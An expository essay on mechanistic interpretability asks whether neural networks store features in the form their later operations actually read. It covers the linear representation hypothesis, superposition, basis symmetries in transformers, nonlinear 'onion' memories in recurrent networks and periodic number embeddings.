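# Whether a neural network stores features in its own computational format, and how to test it

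## What it means for a feature to be stored in a network's own format

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which a training procedure adjusts over many examples until the outputs are good. At each stage between input and output, the network produces a list of intermediate numbers called an activation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by their inner workings, can often recover something familiar from an activation, such as the month a sentence mentions or whether a square on a game board holds a piece. When they recover the month, the network may be computing with it and storing it in the form that its later steps take as input. Or the activation may only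 contain enough information for an observer to work out the month, while the later steps compute with something else.

### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, typically a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

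A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies the stream at each position by weight matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one position with the keys of the others by taking dot products (multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products). The head turns these scores into shares that sum to one, mixes the value vectors in those shares, multiplies the mixture by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. The neuron's result scales a fixed output vector, which is added to the stream. After the last layer,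 a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Apart from some rescaling, each part of a transformer starts by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, which is why so much of the discussion about features concerns directions.

### Directions, and more of them than there is room for

A list of numbers is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate the idea with two features of a text: whether it is about cats, and whether it is happy. Some made-up numbers show how reading works. Let activations have only two entries, let the cat direction be (0.6, 0.8) and let the happy direction be (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to it. A text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 1 has the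 activation

2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.4, 2.2).

Projecting the activation onto the cat direction (taking their dot product) gives the cat value, 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2. Projecting it onto the happy direction gives the happy value, 1. An MLP neuron with input weights 0.6 and 0.8 computes the cat projection as its first step, so it can get the cat value directly even though neither 0.4 nor 2.2 is that value.

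A third feature, whether the text is a question, can be added on the direction (1, 0), but two dimensions have no room for three directions at right angles. If the same text is also a question, with value 1, the activation becomes (1.4, 2.2) and the cat reading rises to 2.6. The extra 0.6 is interference, and it disappears whenever the text is not a question. Storing more features than there are dimensions, on directions that are not all at right angles, is called superposition. It works when only a few features are active on any one input, and it works much better in thousands of dimensions, where very many directions can be almost at right angles.

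The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions that add up in this way. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch) puts it briefly, saying that high-level concepts are "represented linearly as directions in a representation space". The phrase has spread quickly, but researchers don't fully agree on what it means. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

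The usual wording conflates two claims, as Chris Olah pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). One is that each feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense: two features present together give the sum of their vectors, and a stronger feature gives a longer vector. Olah considers the second claim more fundamental. A feature that needs a whole plane can still satisfy it, and most existing methods would still work if such features were found, whereas a failure of addition or scaling would reopen basic questions about how to understand weights. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a possible example of such a failure, a direction that encodes the cosine of an angle. Doubling the cosine gives the cosine of a different angle, or a value that no angle has, rather than a stronger version of the same feature.

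The hypothesis also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that every feature a network uses is a direction, so one good counterexample refutes it. The weak version is that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute the weak version, since a defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of those features. They propose stating the claim separately for each model, location in the model, feature and set of inputs. They also ask researchers to specify whether they mean that a feature can be decoded linearly from the activation or that the rest of the network uses it to produce the output.

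Garg and colleagues found a related gap between what an arbitrary decoder can recover and what a projection can. Suppose that a layer must store *m* features, of which at most *k* are active at a time. If the decoder may be any algorithm, a number of dimensions on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough. If a projection must recover each feature, they proved that about *k*² log *m* dimensions suffice and that about (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) are necessary. Either way, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which favors superposition. But ten times as many active features require roughly ten times as many dimensions with an arbitrary decoder and roughly a hundred times as many with projections. A layer's activations can therefore be sums of feature vectors from which an elaborate decoder can recover every feature exactly but the next layer's weighted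 sums cannot.

A feature's "direction" can mean the vector along which a network writes the feature or the vector that reads it, and the two need not be the same. If the happy direction leaned towards the cat direction, a neuron could still read the cat value without error, provided that its weights were at right angles to the happy direction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that the two kinds of vector also change differently under a change of coordinates. If the scale of the first entry of the activations is doubled, the first entry of a writing vector doubles too, while that of a reading vector must halve to keep the reading the same. Evidence about a vector added to activations to steer a model does not automatically carry over to a vector fitted to read from them, even though both are lists of the same length.

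### Content, vehicle and format

The word "feature" causes confusion because researchers use it both for parts of a network and for the things a network recognises. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls the notion "central yet elusive". In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), Iwan Williams collected examples from two of the field's founding papers. A 2020 article on circuits by Olah and colleagues says that "features are connected by weights", which implies that they are parts of the network. But it also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of a dog. The 2022 paper on superposition by Elhage and colleagues mostly uses the word for things like "the color red, a left-facing curve, or a dog snout", but elsewhere uses it for directions or neurons.

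Williams's remedy is a distinction that philosophers of mind drew long ago for brains, between a representation's content and its vehicle. The content is what the representation is about, such as a month, a curve or the colour of a piece. The vehicle is whatever inside the system carries that content, such as a single neuron or direction. What a model represents and which part of the model represents it are then separate questions, which may need separate methods. The second question has many possible answers, since interpretability researchers have treated single neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits as features, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026).

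Two representations can have the same content and the same kind of vehicle but different formats. Suppose a network has to keep track of the month. It could use one direction and put the months on it in order, with January at 1 and December at 12. Or it could use twelve directions, one for each month, with exactly one active at a time. Both schemes carry the same information, and both use directions as vehicles. In the twelve-direction scheme, a single neuron can detect August by reading the August direction. In the one-direction scheme, a single neuron that fires above a threshold can detect "later than July", but not August alone, because if it fires for August it also fires for September. The network needs a second neuron to exclude the later months.

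*The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo, 2024) gives an account of format that fits this case well. On this account, the operations that representational vehicles can undergo in a system determine their format. Those operations depend on the values each vehicle can take and on how the value of one vehicle limits the values of others. Differences between values count only if the system responds to them. The voltages in a digital computer vary continuously, but the circuits downstream respond only to which of two ranges a voltage falls in, so for computational purposes there are two values. The paper draws a comparison with action figures, which one can sort by which limbs move, how far, and whether moving one leg also moves the other.

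The main biological example is the place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is at a particular spot. Activity in one place cell makes activity in certain others more likely, and the brain can use that structure for tasks that have nothing to do with space. Scientists often say that these cells form a map, but neighbouring cells do not stand for neighbouring places the way neighbouring points on a map do. Looking for a map in the tissue would therefore be a mistake, as would looking in a language model for sentences, pictures or tidy lists of human concepts.

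An account based on operations makes format depend on what the system can do with its vehicles, and we can inspect the weights of an artificial network. This account is more useful here than two rivals. Some philosophers sort formats by content. For Christopher Peacocke, for example, a representation is analogue if it represents magnitudes. But the two ways of storing a month have the same content, so sorting by content wouldn't distinguish them. Others sort formats by how vehicles map to contents, for instance by whether the vehicles are arranged like the things they represent. On that view, twelve activations that happened to lie in calendar order around a circle would have a circular format even if no later step used the circle. The operations account also allows one network to have several formats. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that we should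 expect this of a transformer.

### Native and proxy features

A network may not use an operation that is available to it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representation, and distinguishes four things: an internal state can carry information about something, the information can be useful for the system's goals, it can be in a usable format, and the system can actually use it. Each can be present without the next. The signals that leave the retina contain useful information about which object a person is looking at, but a simple readout could not use it without a good deal of further processing. A rat's brain might store the texture of a maze wall in a usable format without that information affecting where the rat goes.

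Combining the operation-based view of format with the requirement of actual use gives two working definitions. A native feature is a variable that the network's later operations read in the form in which it is stored. A proxy feature is a variable that an observer can recover from the activations but that no later operation reads as such. An operation reads a variable if it takes the variable as an input and its result depends on the variable's value, as the neuron with weights 0.6 and 0.8 did with the cat value. Neither term is standard, and being native is often a matter of degree, because a neuron's weights may line up with a direction only roughly and a weak reading may make little difference to the output.

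Whether a variable is native also depends on the layer. A variable may be a proxy early in a network and native later, once the layers in between have made it explicit, as happens with object identity in the visual system.

The definition of a native feature doesn't require that people can interpret it, so a network might compute with directions that no one has a word for. Lewis Smith points out in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that superposition and the strong linear hypothesis together imply a format in which the network manipulates atoms, and that this picture could be true even if many of the atoms had no interpretable meaning. Conversely, a concept that people find natural can be a proxy for a different variable that the network uses and that correlates with the concept in the data.

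Showing that a state affects behaviour is not enough to show that a feature is native either. Baker and colleagues cite the frog, whose optic tectum responds to small dark moving spots and drives the strike at prey. Researchers have known this for decades and still dispute what the activity represents and in what format. Similarly, if disturbing an activation changes a network's output, this shows only that something in the activation matters. To call the feature native, an experimenter must also show that the proposed variable, in the proposed form, is what affects the output.

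A proxy may be enough for someone who only wants an alarm when a text mentions a certain topic, whether or not the network uses the same signal. But a proxy depends on a correlation between what the observer wants and what the network computes, and nothing in the rest of the network guarantees that the correlation will hold on new inputs. Editing a proxy is riskier still, because the edit may change several things that later layers use without changing the intended one.

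### Features as primitives, as properties and as assumptions

Researchers who use "feature" to mean something inside a network use the word in at least three ways. Many would define features as the primitives of the algorithm that the network carries out, like the variables that a decompiler tries to recover from machine code. In everyday practice, they use the word more loosely for a notable property of the input that the network represents in such a way that changing the representation changes the output sensibly. In much theoretical work, the theorist assumes the features, or feeds them to a small network as separate inputs, and then studies how the network packs them together. The definition of a native feature follows the first use. Evidence that something is a feature in the second sense is much easier to get, and people often present it as though it proved that the thing is a feature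 in the first sense.

The uses can differ widely even for a small network. Suppose a network sorts post into four bins, for domestic letters, foreign letters, domestic parcels and foreign parcels, and a researcher studies it on forty items. One layer holds two variables, whether the item is going abroad and whether it is a parcel, and the output step reads both. The researcher could describe the layer with those two features, with four (one per bin) or with forty (one per item). These descriptions lie on a spectrum from the primitives of the computation, through classes of inputs, to memorised cases.

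All three descriptions can predict the output perfectly on the forty items, but their predictions differ on the forty-first item and when someone intervenes on the network. If the network has one variable for "going abroad", raising it should affect letters and parcels alike, which a list of four unrelated bins gives no reason to expect. The coarser description is still useful, because anyone who has shown that the network treats all foreign parcels alike can check that class once instead of checking every parcel. A network may also have memorised some facts, such as the birthdays of celebrities, in which case the memorised cases are the right level of description.

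For a long time, the only features that researchers could confidently call primitives came from toy models trained on arithmetic-like tasks, and even those were hard to identify. In a small network trained on addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, researchers first confirmed, by checking every possible input, that the MLP in effect multiplied sines and cosines. An early conjecture was that the neurons did this by approximating squares and taking differences, but a later analysis found that they approximated an integral.

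By late 2026, that needs some qualification. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles inside language models. They intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two models of ordinary design, while the models did calendar arithmetic, and they conclude that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in those tasks. The circles are a serious candidate for a primitive outside a toy model, though only for two narrow tasks. For language model features in general, the idea is still a hypothesis under test, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) present it as one in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*.

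Some philosophers doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise the search for "one true decomposition". They suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and control for the purpose at hand, just as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. One of their examples is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features from activations without labels. A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several finer ones, and no principle determines which dictionary is correct.

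Peng and colleagues reply with a mathematical argument. They assume that activations are sums of a few feature vectors from a well-behaved dictionary, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions, no exact description can use fewer active features per input, and any exact description with a smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many active features on some input. In that sense the dictionary is unique. They also derive the prediction that many of the features in a small learned dictionary should reappear in all larger ones. In their experiments, about 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of some 4,000 entries reappeared in every larger size they trained, up to 131,072 entries.

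This result weakens the pluralist case, at least where its assumption holds, but it does not settle whether the features are native. The theorem and the experiment both concern the best way to describe activations, and the most economical description need not list the variables that the next layer reads. In the sorting example, four features with exactly one active at a time might well describe the layer more sparsely than the two that the output step reads. The definition of a native feature is also partly compatible with pluralism, since it allows different later operations to read the same activation in different ways. But it does not allow the choice of features to depend only on the observer's purpose.

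A recovered feature can fail to be native in four ways.

1. The variable is wrong: the observer looks for the colour of a piece, say, while the network keeps track of whose piece it is, as happened with a model trained on the board game Othello.
2. The variable is present but unused: an observer can read the weight of each parcel from the sorting network's activations, and no later step does.
3. The breakdown is wrong: the observer finds four bins where the network computes with two variables, or one broad feature where it computes with several narrow ones.
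4. The shape is wrong: the observer finds a single direction that partly tracks the month, while the network computes with the position of the month on a circle.

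## What the architecture allows, favours and leaves open

If the operations a system can perform determine its formats, then listing those operations narrows down what the formats can be. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, makes this point about brains, arguing that a system can process a representation only if it has components suited to it, so facts about neurons are relevant to which representations people think with. A transformer has a short list of operations, which anyone with the code can read.

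We can test whether an operation treats some axes of an activation as special by changing the activation's coordinates and adjusting the weights on either side to compensate. If the adjusted network gives the same output for every possible input, its behaviour cannot depend on which axes it uses. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such changes, and different components permit different ones. If no adjustment can compensate for a rotation, the component ties the activation to particular axes, and researchers say the activation has a privileged basis.

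### Rotating the residual stream

Let *x* be the residual stream at one token. Each part of a layer reads the stream by computing W_in *x*, where W_in is a weight matrix. It turns the result into some internal vector *h*, and adds W_out *h* to the stream. Now pick any invertible matrix R and change the whole network in two ways:

- Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R, so that W_out becomes R W_out. The table of starting vectors for tokens, and any constants that a layer adds to the stream, get the same treatment.
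- Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by the inverse of R, so that W_in becomes W_in R⁻¹. This includes the final matrix that scores the next token.

The stream now starts as R*x* instead of *x*. The first layer computes W_in R⁻¹ R*x*, which equals W_in *x*, so its queries, keys, values and neuron activations are unchanged. It then writes R W_out *h*, and the stream becomes R*x* + R W_out *h* = R(*x* + W_out *h*), which is R times the old stream. The same happens at every later layer, and the final matrix removes R. As *ARO* (2026) notes, all the layers must share one R because they add to the same sum.

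In the happy-cat example, the activation was (0.4, 2.2), and a neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) read the cat value, 2. Rotating the space so that the cat direction becomes (1, 0) and the happy direction becomes (0, 1) changes the activation to (2, 1) and the neuron's weights to (1, 0), so the neuron still reads 2. The first entry of the stream is now the cat value, which no entry was before the rotation. Every neuron computes the same value in both networks, so "the first entry encodes cats" describes the choice of coordinates rather than how the network works. The claim that a neuron reads the cat direction remains true after the rotation, because the direction and the weights rotate together.

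Normalisation limits the choice of R. Most transformers rescale the stream before each read, and a common method, RMSNorm, divides it by the root mean square of its entries. That number depends only on the vector's length, so R must preserve length, which rules out stretching and leaves only rotations and reflections. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that any such R leaves the output of a transformer with RMSNorm unchanged. They then rotated the activations of large models onto the axes of greatest variation and deleted the least important axes. This removed up to a quarter of Llama-2 70B's parameters while keeping 99 percent of its performance on a set of standard tasks.

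Lengths and angles in the stream have some meaning for the computation, because normalisation depends on length. Without the restriction on R, it could be any invertible matrix, and some choice of R would make two given feature vectors perpendicular. The angle between them would then mean nothing, and neither would the claim that features in superposition are at "almost right angles".

Two details complicate this. LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out the direction whose entries are all equal (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Both methods usually multiply each entry by its own learned factor, called a gain. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) worked out which transformations are still possible if the gains must stay where they are. RMSNorm allows only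 reordering the axes and flipping their signs individually, while LayerNorm allows only reordering them and flipping all the signs together. Transformations within these limits changed the outputs of seven models by at most about 0.0001. Independent sign flips in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its outputs by more than 100.

The gains give the stream a privileged basis in the stored file, but hardly in the computation. A matrix multiplication immediately follows each gain, so the two can be merged into one reading matrix that is again unconstrained. Ashkboos and colleagues did this, and also merged LayerNorm's subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. The file's coordinates still matter to anyone who copies lists of numbers between models. Sweeney took a small set of weight changes that had taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to classify sentences with 94.5 percent accuracy, and moved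 them to a copy of the model with reordered and sign-flipped axes. Accuracy was 94.4 percent when he adjusted the changes to match both the new order and the new signs, and 52.3 percent when he matched only the order.

### Heads and neurons

Attention heads have similar internal freedom. Queries and keys affect attention scores only through their dot products, so if we multiply the queries by an invertible matrix, a matching change to the keys restores every score. The output matrix can likewise undo any invertible change to the values. In many current models, rotary position embedding removes part of this freedom. It encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of entries in the queries and keys by angles that depend on that position. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), the only rotations of queries and keys that still preserve the scores are those within each pair. Rotary embedding therefore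 distinguishes the pairs but not the two axes within a pair, and it doesn't restrict the values.

MLP neurons are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have weighted sums of 3 and −1, and the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is (3, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 90 degrees, we get (1, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1). The rotated neurons preserve the −1 that the original neurons lose, so no adjustment of the outgoing weights can make the two versions agree on all inputs.

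One can renumber the neurons without changing what the network computes, and with ReLU one can also double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. For ReLU, GELU and sigmoid, every permitted change combines a reordering with a rescaling of single neurons, according to *Relative Representations* (2024). *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) proves a kind of converse, that the permitted changes for ReLU are enough to recover the neuron axes. The gated neurons in Llama-style models pass one weighted sum through a nonlinear function and multiply the result by a second weighted sum. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that these neurons can still be rescaled by scaling up the second sum and scaling down the outgoing weights.

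The privileged basis comes from applying the nonlinear function to each neuron separately, not from nonlinearity itself. Zhao and colleagues describe networks whose nonlinear function instead scales a whole vector by an amount that depends on its length, and one can rotate the neurons of these networks freely.

MLP neurons form a privileged basis, so a single neuron is a reasonable candidate for a vehicle, unlike a single entry of the residual stream. This is a reason to examine neurons individually, but it does not guarantee that each has only one content, because the outgoing matrix takes weighted sums over all the neurons and can read a direction spanning hundreds of them as easily as it reads one neuron.

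### Axes that training singles out

In real models, some entries of the residual stream stand out, although the symmetry argument implies that none should. Tim Dettmers found entries up to twenty times larger than any other in large transformers, always at the same few positions in the vector. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates what breaks the symmetry.

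The model tested had 200 million parameters and a stream with 1,280 entries, of which 20 to 60 took on outlying values in a typical layer. The effect was measured using kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher for data with more extreme values. If features lay on random directions, the entries of an activation would follow a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, and applying a random rotation to the same activations reduced it to almost exactly 3.

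Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that has no preferred axes did not remove them. Rotating the whole trained model barely changed its loss, so rounding errors were not the cause either. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and every layer. It learned as well as the original, and its stream had no outliers, but they reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers did their arithmetic. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost vanished. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the most likely remaining cause was Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the weights during training. Adam keeps running statistics for each weight and uses them to set the size of that weight's steps, so training depends on the axes along which the weights are written.

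Later work has largely confirmed it. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice on children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent, whose steps don't depend on the choice of axes, although the latter run took about sixteen times as many steps. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its statistics in rotated coordinates, which nearly eliminated the outliers. *S2D* (2026) surveys this evidence and concludes that the extreme magnitudes are mostly by-products of optimisation that the model can function without.

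A basis can be privileged by an operation that the network performs on every run, as with MLP neurons, or by the network's training history, as with the outlying entries of the stream. Rotating the stream after training can remove these outliers without changing any output. The outlying axes may still be worth examining, because Caples and Neuhaus mention early signs that features learned by sparse autoencoders line up with them, and a feature that happens to lie along an axis can still be native. But a large value in one entry does not show that anything in the network reads that entry separately.

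### Relations that attention can use

So far, the vehicles have been parts of a single activation. Relations between activations can also carry content if some operation responds to them. In a transformer, attention responds to them through the dot products of queries and keys. Mallory argues that attention is powerful in large part because it lets the network compute with information that was only implicit in how two activations relate to each other. An ordinary recurrent network reads a text token by token, compresses it into a single state vector, and never takes the dot product of two tokens' vectors. The distances between those vectors may mirror real similarities, but the network cannot use them as distances.

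Mallory expects several formats in one model, partly because token IDs are arbitrary labels, while vectors elsewhere may have an analogue structure, in which similar vectors stand for similar things. Token 4,018 need not have anything in common with token 4,019, and no step treats the numbers as close. An analogue structure is useful even if nothing measures the similarity, because a little noise then causes only a small error in content. Mallory calls a representation structural only when an operation acts on the relations themselves. A probing study that finds months in calendar order shows at most an analogue structure, and whether the model has structural representation depends on the weights.

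Mallory also distinguishes the number of dimensions in which a medium can vary from the number to which the operations are sensitive. Normalisation offers exact examples. A layer that reads through RMSNorm gives the same result for a stream vector and for one twice as long. The vector's length determines how far the layer's output will turn it, but the layer cannot read that length. In a model where every read passes through LayerNorm, the average of the entries has no effect on what later layers read. If an observer discovered that this average tracked the length of the document, the architecture alone would show that the average was a proxy. Similarly, adding the same constant to all the attention scores leaves the resulting shares unchanged.

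Verdicts this clean are rare. Usually the architecture permits several formats, and one has to find out which one training has produced.

### A memory stored by magnitude

Every component described above reads by taking weighted sums, which favours storing features as directions but does not require it. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports small networks that store features in another way.

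Their networks were gated recurrent units, or GRUs. At each step, a GRU blends its old state with new content. The proportions are set by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each entry of the state. The task was to read up to nine random symbols from a set of thirty and then repeat them. During repetition, each symbol the network produced became its next input. Its only memory was one state vector, which had between 48 and 1,024 entries depending on the network. All sizes learned the task, the smallest with 95 percent accuracy and those with 128 entries or more almost perfectly.

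Csordás and colleagues tested three ideas about the state by editing it and checking whether the network then repeated the sequence with the matching change. The first was that each position has its own subspace, a set of directions reserved for the symbol in that position. The second was that subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring symbols. To test these two, they learned the best rotation and division of the state, then swapped in the relevant part from a run on another sequence. The third was that a symbol's position determines the size of its vector, so they changed a symbol by subtracting its vector and adding another, scaled for that position. The success rates, in percent, were as follows.

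| What the edit assumes | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each neighbouring pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| A scale for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

A toy version that they built shows how storage by scale works. The first symbol's vector enters the state at full size, the second at 0.4 times that, the third at 0.16, and so on. For the sequence *a*, *b*, *c* the state is

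*a* + 0.4*b* + 0.16*c*.

The output step picks the dominant symbol, *a*. When *a* comes back as the next input, the network subtracts it, leaving *b* dominant. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because the network peels off one layer at a time. Every layer uses the same direction for a given symbol, so no direction isolates "the symbol in third place". This suits a small network because it needs only 30 directions. Separate directions for every combination of symbol and position would take about 300, in a state with only 64 entries.

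Probes gave the same result for the 64-entry networks. A linear probe recovered the whole sequence from the state 1 percent of the time, and a small nonlinear network used as a probe did so 4 percent of the time. A probe that peeled off layers in the way just described reached 97 percent. Anyone who had tried only the first two, which are the usual kinds, would have wrongly concluded that the information was missing.

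The strongest evidence for an account of format based on operations comes from a control experiment. Csordás and colleagues retrained the networks without feeding their outputs back in, so the networks could no longer use peeling. The 64-entry networks still solved the task, but now a linear probe succeeded 89 percent of the time, and swapping subspaces for neighbouring pairs worked in 95 percent of cases. The format changed along with the operation available at the output, while the task and the size of the memory stayed the same.

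These networks are counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, at least if it covers all neural networks. How much they matter for language models is less clear. An onion works only for reading a sequence in a fixed order, it appeared only where space was very limited, and Csordás and colleagues did not look for it in transformers, though they suspect it could arise there. The bottom row of the table shows that editing by scale also works in the largest networks, although those have a clean subspace for every position. Csordás and colleagues explain that all the networks close their gates in sequence, so an edit by scale can imitate the real mechanism. An edit can therefore produce the right output even if it is based on an incorrect description of the format.

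### Number embeddings that look periodic

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly language models' embeddings, or starting vectors, for the numbers 0 to 999 repeat at regular intervals along the number line. Every pretrained model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10, including word vectors from the 2010s and models that are not transformers. These spikes do not by themselves establish that all the models encode a number's last digit. Research on how language models add has emphasised such periodic features.

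To test the conclusion, Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They fitted linear probes to predict *n* mod 10, the last digit of *n*, from the embedding of *n*, and scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect prediction. The transformer scored 85, or about 86 percent of last digits correct. Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent design, scored 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed at chance, although its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. A baseline with no network, which represented each number by how often it occurs in the training text, also stayed at chance. People write round numbers more often than their neighbours, which is enough to produce spikes.

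The embeddings can show a Fourier spike at period 10 even when a probe finds nothing. If we sort the thousand embeddings into ten classes by last digit, the between-class scatter measures how far the class means lie from the overall mean, and the within-class scatter measures how far individual embeddings lie from their own class mean. Fu and colleagues proved that the total Fourier power at period 10 and its overtones equals the number of embeddings times the between-class scatter (summed over all dimensions). A spike therefore shows that the class means differ, but it doesn't measure the spread within the classes, and a probe's success depends on both.

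Suppose that an embedding had a single entry, equal to five times the last digit plus random noise with a standard deviation of 100. Across a thousand numbers, the noise largely averages out and the spike stands out. But a probe has to classify one number at a time, and the noise in a single number is large compared with the differences between digits, which are at most 45. The best possible probe would be right about 12 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Fu and colleagues prove in general that, however large the power, there are embeddings for which even the best linear probe does only marginally better than chance.

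Conversely, if the power is zero, all the class means coincide and no linear probe can separate the classes cleanly. The theorem as stated, that no linear probe can then beat chance, is slightly too strong. If one class has the values −2, 1 and 1 and another has 2, −1 and −1, both means are zero, but a threshold at zero classifies four of the six values correctly. A spike is still necessary for clean separation, which is the property at issue here.

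The LSTM fits this explanation. A linear probe depends on the best ratio of between-class to within-class scatter along any direction, and this ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. The LSTM's embeddings varied enormously along some directions, which hid the periodic signal there. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer, made the within-class scatter much more even. Kappa then rose from chance to 85 for telling odd from even, and to 39 for the last digit. The LSTM was also smaller than the transformer and had no normalisation, which may also have contributed to the difference between them. But the residual connections were the only change in this last experiment, so they clearly matter.

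### What data, tokenizer and optimiser decide

Fu and colleagues also kept the transformer fixed and changed its training data. When they replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random by overall frequency, the spikes remained but the probes performed at chance. When they moved whole runs of numbers into unrelated texts, which kept the usual neighbouring numbers but removed the original context, kappa for the last digit dropped from 85 to 29. Kappa was 41 when the model was limited to two tokens of context and 72 when it was limited to 64. The model evidently draws on several kinds of evidence about how people use numbers, and each helps make the last digit linearly readable.

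The choice of optimiser mattered less, and no optimiser was consistently better. Muon, a newer optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole, beat a variant of Adam for the transformer (85 against 72) and for Gated DeltaNet (78 against 70). For Mamba-2, another recurrent design, the Adam variant did better (80 against 77).

When a model learns only arithmetic, the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, can determine whether the embeddings separate numbers by their remainders. In the tokenizer that Fu and colleagues used, a token holds up to three digits. A model adding nine-digit numbers must therefore produce the answer in pieces, each a sum that wraps around at 1,000. Since the prime factors of 1,000 are 2 and 5, this favours embeddings that separate numbers by their remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, and probes recovered these remainders almost perfectly with either optimiser.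 When every operand and answer fitted into one token, nothing wrapped around. The probes then stayed near chance, and the Fourier spectrum varied with the optimiser and the random starting point. In base 15, the probes could recover remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15.

Fu and colleagues call the separable kind of structure functional, but a successful probe shows only that an observer can read the last digit from the embeddings, not that later layers use it in that form. They have some indirect evidence that the structure helps. When they then trained the models on addition, the one that had learned from intact text improved markedly faster than the one that had seen randomised numbers.

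### Whether different networks converge

If networks arrived at the same representations despite differences in design, that would suggest the representations reflect the subject matter rather than the peculiarities of one model. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued for the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models of different designs, trained on different kinds of data such as text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their evidence comes from comparing which inputs each model represents similarly. This comparison doesn't depend on the choice of axes, which is appropriate because a network's activations can be rotated so freely.

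There are good reasons to expect some convergence. According to *Relative Representations*, the symmetries of activation functions help explain why networks with different random starting points end up with similar structures. Shared data is another reason. Fu and colleagues report that Karkada and colleagues (2026) found the months arranged in a circle even in simple word vectors, and traced this to patterns of word co-occurrence. Models that share the necessary conditions also agree on the last digit. Probes for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect in pretrained models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

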